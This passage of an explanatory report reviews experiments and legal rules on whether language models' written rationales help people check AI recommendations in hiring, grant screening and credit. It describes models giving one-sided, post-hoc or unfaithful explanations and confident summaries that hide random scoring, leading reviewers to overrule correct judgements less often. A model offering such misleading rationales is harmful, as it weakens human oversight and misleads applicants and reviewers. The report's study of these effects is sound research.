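For one-sided explanations, the Bayes factor is 84/82, or about 1.02, so a "helpful" rating is almost no evidence that the answer is right. For traces, the Bayes factor is about 1.2, which is still weak evidence.

People who found a trace helpful accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 11 of 49. The trace may have persuaded them, but they rated it after judging the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. Either way, the people who reported understanding the model best were the least likely to notice its mistakes. The exception was two-sided explanations, where people who found them helpful accepted slightly fewer wrong answers.

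Many users take a model's explanation as an account of its reasoning. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses were at least partly faithful explanations of how it had reached its answers, some because the responses went step by step and others because they cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

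In the main experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong, and asked it why that answer was correct. The model had not chosen the answers itself, so its explanations could not have shown how it chose them.

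## Mock hiring managers who see the model's reasoning

Employers keep people involved in automated hiring partly because people know things the model does not. A recruiter who has met an applicant can overrule a recommendation based only on the written application. In November 2025, researchers reported an experiment on whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people less likely to use such knowledge. They had preregistered it, filing their plan before collecting the data. The experiment measured agreement and correctness, but not faithfulness.

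### A score that the model lacked

The 752 participants, recruited online, played hiring managers. Each applicant had a score from 1 to 5 for education and another for experience. The researchers set the right decision for every applicant with a hiring formula, so they could mark each answer. Participants earned $4 plus a bonus of up to $3 for their performance in each of two phases.

For each applicant, participants first decided alone whether to hire. They then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. One group saw the recommendation with no reasoning, one with brief reasoning, and one with extensive reasoning.

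In the first phase, participants had no information about the applicants that the model lacked. In the second, they also saw a score for "personality fit", which counted towards the right decision. The researchers told them that the model did not have this score.

As a made-up example, suppose the right decision is to hire anyone whose three scores add up to at least 9. An applicant with 1 for education, 3 for experience and 5 for personality fit should get the job. A model that is given only the first two scores would reasonably recommend rejection, because anyone with those scores and a lower fit score would fall short. The participant should overrule the model, even though its rationale could be plausible and entirely faithful.

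### The reasoning that participants read

The reasoning came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received ten past hiring decisions and the new applicant's scores for education and experience. In one printed example, the applicant scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief version, about 60 words long, argues that the employer should not hire this applicant because it had turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. The extensive version, about three times as long, opens with the same passage and adds two more arguments against hiring.

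Both versions sound more certain than the past decisions justify. The employer had rejected people who scored 4 for education and 3 or 4 for experience, but had hired someone with the same education score and only 2 for experience. Two other past applicants had identical scores, but the employer hired only one of them. The brief version mentions none of this. The extensive version mentions the person hired with less experience, but only to say that the new applicant does not fit that profile.

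Some of the certainty may come from the editing. Gemini's raw reasoning was too long to show, so the researchers prompted a model to condense it into "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision". They asked for a first-person narrative that read as if the writer were still working out what to do. For the brief version, they required a clear decision and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read a one-sided case, written after the decision to look like the thinking that led to it. Even if Gemini's raw reasoning was faithful, the edited text may not have been.

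### More agreement, less use of the extra score

In the second phase, participants who saw reasoning followed the model more often and gained less accuracy from the personality score:

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model | Accuracy gained from the personality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0% |

The increase in agreement is about one more decision in every 25. It looks larger to an employer who relies on people to overrule the model, because participants went against the recommendation almost a fifth less often, in 18.3% of cases with extensive reasoning compared with 22.7% without reasoning. The gain from the personality score also shrank by almost a fifth.

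Anchoring cannot account for this difference, though it is a common explanation for why people follow advice. It is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters, and participants had made their own decision before they saw the model's. The model's recommendation alone cannot account for the difference either, because the group without reasoning also saw a recommendation.

Nor did participants wrongly assume that the model had already considered personality fit. Other research suggests that telling them otherwise should have helped a good deal. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports experiments in which people predicted demand for products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average the two predictions with a fixed weight, w:

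final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100, and a shopkeeper who knows about a local festival expects 180. If the shopkeeper gives each prediction a weight of 0.5, they settle on 140, which wastes much of what they know. The next week they know nothing special, guess 80 and settle on 90, although they have no good reason to depart from the algorithm's 100. In one experiment, this habit of using the same weight each time increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling people which information the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked.

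The mock hiring managers had that kind of help, and the model's reasoning still made them use the personality score less. The reasoning did not include anything about personality fit, so it gave them no grounds to think the score mattered less than they had supposed.

The model's reasoning might have given participants grounds to take the other two scores more seriously. Someone who reads a detailed case against an applicant may conclude that the applicant was far below the standard, which a bare "do not hire" does not show. But if participants had weighed the arguments this way, three arguments should have persuaded them noticeably more than one. Agreement was only 0.4 percentage points higher with the extensive version. The researchers conclude that people treat the presence of reasoning as a cue to trust the model, which fits these figures.

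Waiting time could have been another cue, since people may trust a model more when it seems to think for longer. The reasoning appeared at 20 words a second, so the brief text in the example took about three seconds. The group without reasoning saw a message saying the AI was thinking, displayed for as long as the brief reasoning would have taken to appear, so the delay does not explain the 4-point difference between this group and the one shown brief reasoning.

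### When following the model helped

Showing the reasoning had a better effect in the first phase, when participants had no information that the model lacked. They followed the model more, and their accuracy rose modestly. The people who saw reasoning may therefore have started from a higher level, so their smaller gain from the personality score doesn't prove that they made worse decisions overall. Whether an employer should show the reasoning depends on the reviewer's job. More agreement with the model may be harmless or useful if the reviewer has only the application that the model was given, but it defeats part of the purpose if the reviewer is there to add what they learned at an interview.

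The effects were small, and real hiring does not follow a formula with three numbers. About 61% of the participants said they had some hiring experience, but they were online volunteers working for a bonus. Recruiters who answer for their choices might stick more firmly to their own judgement. The problem could be worse in practice, though, because recruiters have to work out for themselves what the model has missed, whereas the participants received it as a labelled score. The model saw no names, so the experiment did not involve the kind of hidden bias that researchers have found by changing the names on résumés.

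### Confidence and trust in other tasks

The confident tone of the edited reasoning may have contributed to the result. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the tone and soundness of rationales separately in an experiment with 68 people. Participants saw a model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The researchers prepared a sound rationale and a flawed one for each answer. The flawed rationale for Miami places the city in California, then says it lies on the Atlantic and so is not on the West Coast. Some rationales ended by saying that the model was certain of its thinking, and others by saying that it was hesitant.

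| Rationale | Answers accepted | Trust in the answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 |
| Model says it is certain | 96% | 4.14 |
| No statement about certainty | 91% | 3.97 |
| Model says it is hesitant | 84% | 3.75 |

Readers did notice bad reasoning, and several said that a mismatch between the rationale and the answer made them wary. Anyone who knows where Miami is can accept the answer and ignore the rationale, so the high acceptance rate for flawed rationales is not alarming in itself. The effect of the added sentence is harder to defend, because the sentence was part of the experiment and had no connection to how reliable the answer was. Changing it from hesitant to certain changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, while the difference between sound and flawed reasoning changed it by 8.

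*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a larger preregistered experiment, measured trust separately from performance. It gave 559 people ten law-school admission questions and a model to consult. The model alone answered five correctly. One group saw only its answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer.

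| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Correct answers (out of 10) | Own estimate of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.61 | 6.18 | 7.92 |
| Answer and summary | 3.83 | 6.11 | 8.07 |
| Full trace, then answer | 3.80 | 5.46 | 7.91 |

Summaries increased trust without improving performance. People who read full traces did worse than the other groups but believed they had done just as well. The traces came from a smaller model than the summaries, so their length may not have caused the worse performance. The comparison between summaries and answers without reasoning avoids this problem because both came from GPT-5.

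Cohen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the same kind of question. Their students corrected more of a model's mistakes when they had its explanations. A summary of a model's reasoning may be less useful for checking an answer than an explanation written for the reader. Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether the summaries or traces were faithful.

### Human resources managers and explained rankings

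Professionals can also like an explanation without understanding the system better. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 human resources (HR) managers in Germany. They based their materials on a real product's advertised dashboard, which ranks applicants and shows how well each one's skills match the job. In the advertisement, the top candidate had a much lower skill match than the candidates ranked below it, and nothing on the screen explained why.

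The managers first assessed a plain mock-up of the dashboard with three ranked applicants. They then assessed a second version with one of three kinds of explanation, assigned at random:

- **Important features** named what had influenced each applicant's rank, such as expected salary or work experience.
- **"What if?"** gave a change that would alter the rank. The third applicant, for example, would come first with five more years of experience.
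- **Ranking criteria** listed general rules for the whole ranking, such as more than five years' experience and an expected salary below €50,000.

The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each version was, and whether they could act on it. Kalff and Simbeck averaged these five ratings. To measure objective understanding, they asked the managers to answer yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average.

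The managers also rated their own knowledge of AI on 15 statements, such as being able to explain how machine learning works. The researchers used these answers to sort the managers into low, medium and high AI literacy. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the plain dashboard first and the explained one second, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation added | Average rating, all managers | Correct answers, low literacy | Correct answers, medium literacy | Correct answers, high literacy |
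|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 3.10 to 3.31* | 2.70 to 2.48 | 2.75 to 2.95 | 1.98 to 3.35* |
| "What if?" | 2.81 to 3.10* | 2.93 to 2.36* | 2.59 to 2.32 | 2.29 to 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.85 to 3.11* | 2.73 to 2.17* | 2.68 to 2.20* | 2.48 to 2.04* |

All three explanations raised the average rating. The increases were significant among managers with medium or high literacy, but not among those with low literacy. Understanding improved significantly in only one of the nine groups and worsened significantly in four, including all three that saw the ranking criteria.

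The one improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The highly literate managers who later saw important features had scored only 1.98 on the plain dashboard, while highly literate managers in the other two groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same screen. Kalff and Simbeck call the result "astonishing" and warn of a possible bias in that group. If these managers had started from the other two groups' average of about 2.4, they would have improved by about 1 correct answer instead of 1.4. That would still be substantial, so a simple list of influences may well help some readers.

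In all three groups, managers who claimed high AI literacy gave fewer correct answers on the plain dashboard than those who claimed low literacy. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. Managers who feel sure of their knowledge may be less willing to answer "you can't tell", which was the right response whenever the screen did not settle the question. Extra information could have a similar effect by making an unanswerable question look answerable. An employer who chose reviewers for their self-declared knowledge of AI might therefore pick those who misread the screen most often.

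### What a satisfaction survey would have reported

An employer that had collected only the ratings would have concluded that all three explanations worked, and might have preferred the two that reduced correct answers on average. The average rating rose by 0.21 for important features, 0.29 for "what if?" and 0.26 for the ranking criteria. If each version had had the same mix of literacy levels, the number of correct answers would have risen by about 0.5 for important features, and fallen by about 0.2 for "what if?" and about 0.5 for the ranking criteria. The only explanation that helped on average had the smallest increase in ratings, although the three increases are too similar to rank with confidence.

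Ratings and correct answers diverged most among managers with medium literacy who saw the ranking criteria. Their ratings rose by about 0.5, the largest increase in any group, while their correct answers fell from 2.68 to 2.20. Judged by ratings alone, the explanation would have seemed to help this group most.

The order of the dashboards weakens these comparisons. Everyone saw the plain version first, and no group saw it twice, so fatigue might explain some of the wrong answers, and participants might have given higher ratings because they noticed that an explanation had been added. The dashboards were also mock-ups, so the experiment could not test whether the explanations were faithful to a model, and the managers did not actually hire anyone. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that neither people's opinions of an explanation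 nor their performance on substitute tasks reliably predicts how well they will make decisions with a system's help.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) avoided the problem of order by giving different people different explanations. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension, and then took a test without help. After each practice case, one group read a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another group read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group read no explanations.

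In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. Yet the two groups with explanations did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the AI agent (p = 0.84). Satisfaction also had almost no correlation with people's errors (−0.07).

A more specific question was somewhat more informative. When Shymanski and colleagues asked people whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases, those who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But the ratings for useful and empty explanations still did not differ significantly (p = 0.09). People who did well tended to credit the explanations, whichever kind they had read.

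## Funding applications screened with and without written reasons

In a 2024 field experiment on funding applications, reviewers followed a model's recommendations more often when it gave reasons. An organisation that knows satisfaction surveys can mislead might take this as a sign that the reasons work, and an early summary of the experiment treated it as a success. Later versions of the paper compare the decisions with an expert panel's and are less favourable. The experiment measured how far the rationales swayed people and whether the resulting decisions were good, but not whether the rationales were faithful.

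### Forty-eight submissions and five criteria

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions that fund social enterprises. Staff reject about half of the entries in a first round, before outside judges choose finalists. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this first round in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. They randomly selected 48 of the 531 submissions to a 2024 health equity challenge and had 228 people screen them. The 72 experts were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The 156 community screeners were students and recent graduates, most of them from an undergraduate business course.

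A submission passes only if it meets all five of MIT Solve's criteria:

1. It is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. It has reached at least the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the challenge question.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

Regular screeners told the researchers that they treat the second, third and fourth criteria as objective (for example, whether a team has built a prototype) and the other two as subjective (for example, whether its idea deserves an hour of someone's attention).

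GPT-4 assessed each submission against one criterion at a time. Its prompt included one submission that had passed and one that had failed the year before, along with an instruction to pass only submissions that clearly met the criterion. It wrote out its reasoning, then gave a percentage for how likely the submission was to meet the criterion. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail. They chose that cut-off, which they call somewhat arbitrary, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. GPT-4 recommended 20 submissions and rejected 28, 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

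The experiment compared three conditions. In one, screeners had no recommendation. In another, which the paper calls "black box AI", they saw GPT-4's verdict on each criterion. In the third, "narrative AI", they saw the verdicts with a written reason of around 200 words. Each person worked under two conditions, in random order, and screened 5 to 15 submissions in each. They always had the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, a little over 20 for each submission in each condition.

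### Where the reasons changed decisions

The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's. People in the first column never saw its recommendation, so their figures show how often they would have agreed anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Submissions | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
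| Reject on subjective criteria | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The written reasons made a difference only in the last row, where they raised agreement with GPT-4 by 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). People were also least inclined to agree with GPT-4 on their own in that row. Experts did not appear less influenced by the reasons than community screeners. After controlling for the submission, reasons raised the rejection rate by about 14 points among experts and 11 among community screeners.

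The p-value somewhat overstates the certainty, because each screener made several decisions and all the evidence in the last row comes from GPT-4's reasons for rejecting only 17 submissions.

Anyone who rejected a submission had to name the criterion it failed. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on objective criteria and gave reasons, almost half of the people who also rejected it named a subjective criterion instead. Some of them may have reached the same verdict independently, and others may have accepted GPT-4's verdict without being convinced by its reasons.

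### Compliance taken for effectiveness

*The Future of Decision-Making*, which summarizes the working paper for executives and comes from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, says that the version with reasons "stood out as particularly effective", especially for subjective criteria. As evidence, it says that people were more likely to follow the recommendations because the rationale added "credibility and context". It also describes screeners who had GPT-4's help as more discerning because they rejected more submissions.

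Neither observation is evidence of better screening. GPT-4 rejected 58% of the submissions and unaided screeners rejected 32%, so screeners who moved towards GPT-4's answers would reject more submissions whether those answers were good or bad. The summary includes a warning that people might accept the reasons uncritically, but no measure of how often they were right to accept them.

Compliance with a model's recommendations can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 100 funding applications, 70 of them weak and 30 good.

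| | Weak submissions rejected | Good submissions rejected | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 50 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 60% | 70 |
| Recommendation and reason | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 74% | 68 |

People reject 14 more applications when they see the reasons. Fewer than half of those, only 6, are weak, so accuracy falls. An organisation that tracked only the third column would still report a clear success.

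Counting correct decisions may still understate the harm. If a weak submission passes the first round of a competition like MIT Solve's, the outside judges can reject it later, but they never see a good submission that a screener rejected.

### What changed between versions

The 2024 working paper has a better test of effectiveness in its appendix. MIT Solve judges, each assigned six of the 48 submissions at random, scored them on four qualities. If screeners choose well, the submissions they pass should have higher scores than the ones they reject. The paper's regression implies these gaps between the two:

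| Quality scored by the judges | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

GPT-4's recommendations helped people choose better submissions. Adding reasons made this improvement slightly larger for feasibility and smaller for the other three qualities. The working paper concludes that people did best with recommendations alone, but their lead over the group with reasons is small enough to be due to chance. The scores provide no evidence that the extra compliance on subjective criteria improved the selection.

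The researchers later renamed the paper and made this comparison its main focus. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report on the same 3,002 decisions. They find that people screened better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Adding reasons made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve the quality of their decisions. They also warn that reasons may lead people to reject more unconventional submissions with high potential.

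The newest version of the study goes further, finding that "black-box recommendations improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). This version compares each decision with the view of an expert panel. The reasons substantially increased false negatives, which are submissions that a screener rejected but the panel would have advanced. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a software consultancy's account of the study, the panel had four members, and the reasons also reduced the opposite error, passing submissions that the panel would have rejected. Reasons therefore seem to have made people stricter with both weak and strong submissions.

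The 2025 and 2026 versions differ on whether people who saw reasons screened better than people who had no help. Both use the same 228 screeners, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers scored the decisions. This makes the comparison less dependable than the finding that adding reasons to recommendations did not improve decisions, which holds in all three versions.

### Correct overrides that disappeared

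The newest version calls a reviewer's correct decision to overrule the model a "productive override." Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, describes how reasons affected such decisions in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a business school podcast from ESSEC Knowledge. When GPT-4 rejected submissions that the experts had rated highly, people who saw only its recommendation overruled it 80% of the time, and people who also saw its reasons did so 40% of the time.

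The first figure suggests that most people could tell without help that these submissions were good. Reading the reasons led people to misjudge submissions they would otherwise have judged correctly. Unlike the mock hiring managers, they had no information beyond the application, which GPT-4 had also read.

The fall from 80% to 40% probably describes very few submissions. Across the 17 that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria, reasons reduced overrides from 56% to 44.5%, or by 11.5 points. If overrides fell by 40 points on five of those submissions and stayed the same on the other 12, the average fall would be

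5 × 40 / 17 ≈ 11.8 points

So five submissions would account for the entire decline. More submissions could have contributed only if reasons made people overrule GPT-4 more often on some of the others. About 20 people judged each submission in each condition, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who took part. But one unusually persuasive rationale, or one submission that the experts overrated, could change the size of the effect considerably.

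### Whether the text replaced checking

In a passage that Wright quotes, the researchers argue that the reasons worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". On this account, people who see only a "fail" check the application to find out what is wrong, while people who see a written reason feel they already know. Lane and colleagues add that people followed the recommendations more when the text was persuasive and when GPT-4's assessments were consistent across the criteria, which suggests that people took coherence as a sign of quality.

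In the 2024 version, Lane and colleagues looked for evidence of checking in people's mouse clicks. Software recorded clicks for 1,959 of the decisions, from every group except MIT Solve's own staff. They then estimated how the chance of passing a submission changed as people clicked more. The table gives the change, in percentage points, for someone who clicked about 2.7 times as often (one unit on the paper's logarithmic scale).

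| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on objective criteria | −39 | −22 | −11 |
| Reject on subjective criteria | −10 | −31 | −22 |

The working paper's estimates imply that people who engaged more with GPT-4's objective rejections overrode them less, although the paper says they overrode them more, especially when they saw reasons. Overriding a rejection means passing the submission, and every number in the table is negative, so people who clicked more overrode less in both groups that saw recommendations. The negative link between clicking and passing was weaker in those groups than among people who saw no recommendations. The paper seems to have mistaken the difference between two groups for the effect within one of them.

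The researchers suggest that, for subjective rejections, people who saw only a recommendation clicked around to find out why GPT-4 had objected, while people given a written reason didn't need to. The results fit this explanation only loosely, because the link between clicking and rejecting was not much weaker when people had reasons (−22, against −31). Clicks are also a crude measure of checking, because the count doesn't distinguish clicks on the application from clicks on GPT-4's reasons, and rejecting a submission may have taken an extra click, since people had to select the failed criterion.

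Decision times provide better support. People spent about as long on each submission whether or not it came with a written reason. A 200-word reason takes around 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, a third of the time allowed, so anyone who read one in full must have spent less time on the application. But people may have skimmed the reasons, and the time limit may have forced a trade-off that reviewers with more time would not face.

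If written reasons made people check less in general, they should also have increased agreement with the recommendations on the objective criteria, where there are facts to check. They did not, but people already followed 82% of those recommendations without reasons, which left less room for an increase. It is not clear how people could independently verify a subjective criterion, such as whether an application deserves a reviewer's time, because no line in the application settles it. On those criteria, the reasons may have replaced people's own opinions more than they replaced fact-checking, or they may have convinced people that MIT Solve's standard was higher than they had thought.

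Experts who check GPT-4's suggestions more closely may still agree with them. Léonard Boussioux, one of the lead researchers, says in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts seemed to look for proof for or against the suggestions, and that this mostly led them to agree.

A direct test would give some screeners a fluent but empty reason, or the reason for a different submission with the details changed. If these raised compliance as much as the real reasons, the content of the reasons could hardly explain the increase. Researchers could also record which parts of the application people opened, and ask for a provisional decision before showing GPT-4's. In interviews after the experiment, several screeners suggested forming an opinion first.

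### The panel, the model and the missing test of faithfulness

The benchmark was itself expert opinion, and none of the versions tracks which submissions went on to improve anyone's health. In the 2024 analysis, the judges came from MIT Solve and GPT-4 had learned from examples of MIT Solve's past decisions, so part of the agreement between them may reflect the organisation's tastes. Experts can also undervalue unconventional ideas. If these experts did, the reasons might have done more harm than it appears. With only 48 submissions, such errors may not cancel out, because each misjudged submission affects more than 20 decisions in every condition.

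The recommendations came from a version of GPT-4 Turbo that newer models have since surpassed. A better model would presumably reject fewer good submissions, so there would be fewer cases where people should overrule it, but they might find its reasons harder to resist. The experiment also forced every recommendation into pass or fail, which was harsher than necessary. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool from the same partnership that had a third category, "To Review".

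Lane and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's reasons were not faithful, calling them plausible narratives rather than genuine insights into how it reached its verdict. That may be too pessimistic, since GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before it gave a percentage, and the researchers say that the text influenced the percentage. A reason might therefore be a fair account of why a submission scored, say, 70% on quality.

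GPT-4 could not cite the 75% cut-off because the printed prompt does not mention it, so the rationale could not fully explain why the submission failed. A screener would see "fail" beside a rationale from a model that had estimated a 70% chance that the submission met the criterion. The researchers could have used counterfactuals to test whether the weaknesses named in the rationale affected the result.

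## What review rules and rating forms check

Lane and colleagues could study how people responded to GPT-4's reasons without knowing whether the reasons were faithful. An organisation with a legal duty to explain its decisions may have to address that question, because some rules require an explanation to be accurate as well as clear. Those rules give less guidance on how to check accuracy.

### The customer with a good credit score

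An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found that CK could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company behind the check, later gave CK a score that showed very good credit and explained that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

CK could hardly dispute a good score, and the score did not seem to describe the assessment behind the refusal. CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. A court in Vienna asked what that phrase requires.

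The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the company cannot just hand over a complex formula or a description of every step. If CK's stated score differed from the result behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both clear and accurate, and an explanation can be one without the other.

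The Viennese court had also asked whether CK should receive enough information to check the explanation. Its expert thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the formula, CK's data and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could test whether the rule was real. The Court of Justice did not require any of this. It suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This would be a counterfactual test like those the auditor ran on the invented job application, but the company would run it and report the answer.

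If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could then also check whether the explanation is true, but only in the few cases that reach it.

This right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, but the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The right may not apply if a recruiter really makes the decision. The UK has similar rules, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers who wanted to stay outside them. The ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?* describes a tension between hiring efficiently and keeping people meaningfully involved in each decision,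 which was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates. A recruiter who only checks that the model's reason reads well may not be involved enough to take the decision outside either set of rules.

### A right to explanation that may not apply yet

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions people make using a system's output. People significantly affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements if they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. A private funding competition like MIT Solve's is not on the list.

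The article does not separately require explanations to be accurate. An explanation that misstated the main elements of a decision would presumably breach it, but those are elements of the employer's decision, not of the model's output. Suppose the model recommends rejecting the invented applicant because of the graduation year but gives "no team leadership" as the reason. A recruiter agrees and rejects the applicant. The employer could truthfully give the lack of leadership as the main element of its decision, and the applicant would still not learn about the graduation year.

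It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not postponed. But the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for the requirements on those systems. An employer could therefore argue that the right exists but that no system yet falls under it. The postponed requirements include human oversight, which means that the people supervising a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it.

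### Accuracy in American credit notices

US credit law has the plainest accuracy requirement. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to its official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that relied on a factor such as "age of automobile" must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. Readers would probably give that reason a low rating, but the rule requires it because it is true. The clarity requirement is weaker, since the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

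The commentary also describes acceptable ways to select the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor in its scoring system with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. If an applicant has 10 points for credit history against an average of 25, and 18 for income against an average of 20, credit history comes first. This works because the scoring system stores separate points for each factor. A language model that reads an application has no such list of points, so a lender using one would need another way to identify which factors mattered. Regulators can examine a lender's records and applicants can sue, but only after the notice has gone out.

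The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the standards most explicitly, in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It proposes four voluntary principles: a system should give reasons for its outputs, its intended audience should be able to understand the reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of what it was designed for. NIST calls the second principle "meaningful" and the third "explanation accuracy", which it distinguishes from the accuracy of the decision.

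| Standard | Clarity | Accuracy | Who can check accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Concise, intelligible and easily accessible | The procedure and principles "actually applied" | A data protection authority or court, if a case reaches it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful" | No separate requirement | The article names nobody |
| Regulation B commentary | Specific reasons, but no need to explain how they counted | The factors actually considered or scored | Regulators and courts, after the notice |
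| NIST's principles | Understandable to the intended audience | Correctly reflects the reason for the output or the process | Whoever adopts the principles |

None of the four gives a test for rationales written by a language model. An organisation could meet the clarity standards by asking readers what they think, but it has to examine the model to meet the accuracy standards.

### Recruiters' feedback on a bank's system

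Mombelli's *Interpretable Language Models for Transparent Decision-Making in Business-Critical Domains* describes a recruiting tool developed with a large European bank. A language model scores each résumé and explains the score. Recruiters review the score and the explanation, give feedback on both and keep control of the decision.

The developers also tested whether the explanations stayed stable, whether the model's outputs matched standards set by experts, and whether the model extracted relevant and correct facts from the résumés. The fact check would catch a rationale that included an invented job or degree. But a model can give the same false reason every time, and agreement with experts shows that the explanation resembles what an expert would have said. None of the checks Mombelli describes would reveal that a score depended on something the explanation left out.

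Mombelli distinguishes what a model says from how it reasons, and plans to study models' internal workings. The tool is only one example, so it cannot show how common this kind of review is.

### Ten copies of the same CV

In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It published the results in July as *Humanless Resources?*. Two of its staff posed as applicants, one for a legal job and one for a technology job. The group posted ten identical listings for each job and sent the same CV to all ten (*Technical Annex*, 2026).

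On Talenteria, the lawyer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. Privacy International later set the platform to reject candidates who scored below 6, so the same CV could have led to a rejection or an interview. The platform also applied the rule inconsistently. It put two technology candidates who had scored 2.83 in the "reject" folder, but not others with the same score.

Both platforms also wrote a summary of how well the candidate matched the job. According to one of Talenteria's summaries, for a legal application that scored 7, the candidate had less than three years of relevant experience and would have needed seven years for a higher score. A recruiter would probably find this clear. But every copy of the CV showed the same experience, so neither that experience nor anything else about the candidate can explain why some copies scored nearly two points more than others. A recruiter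 who saw one application and one summary would see no sign that chance had affected the score.

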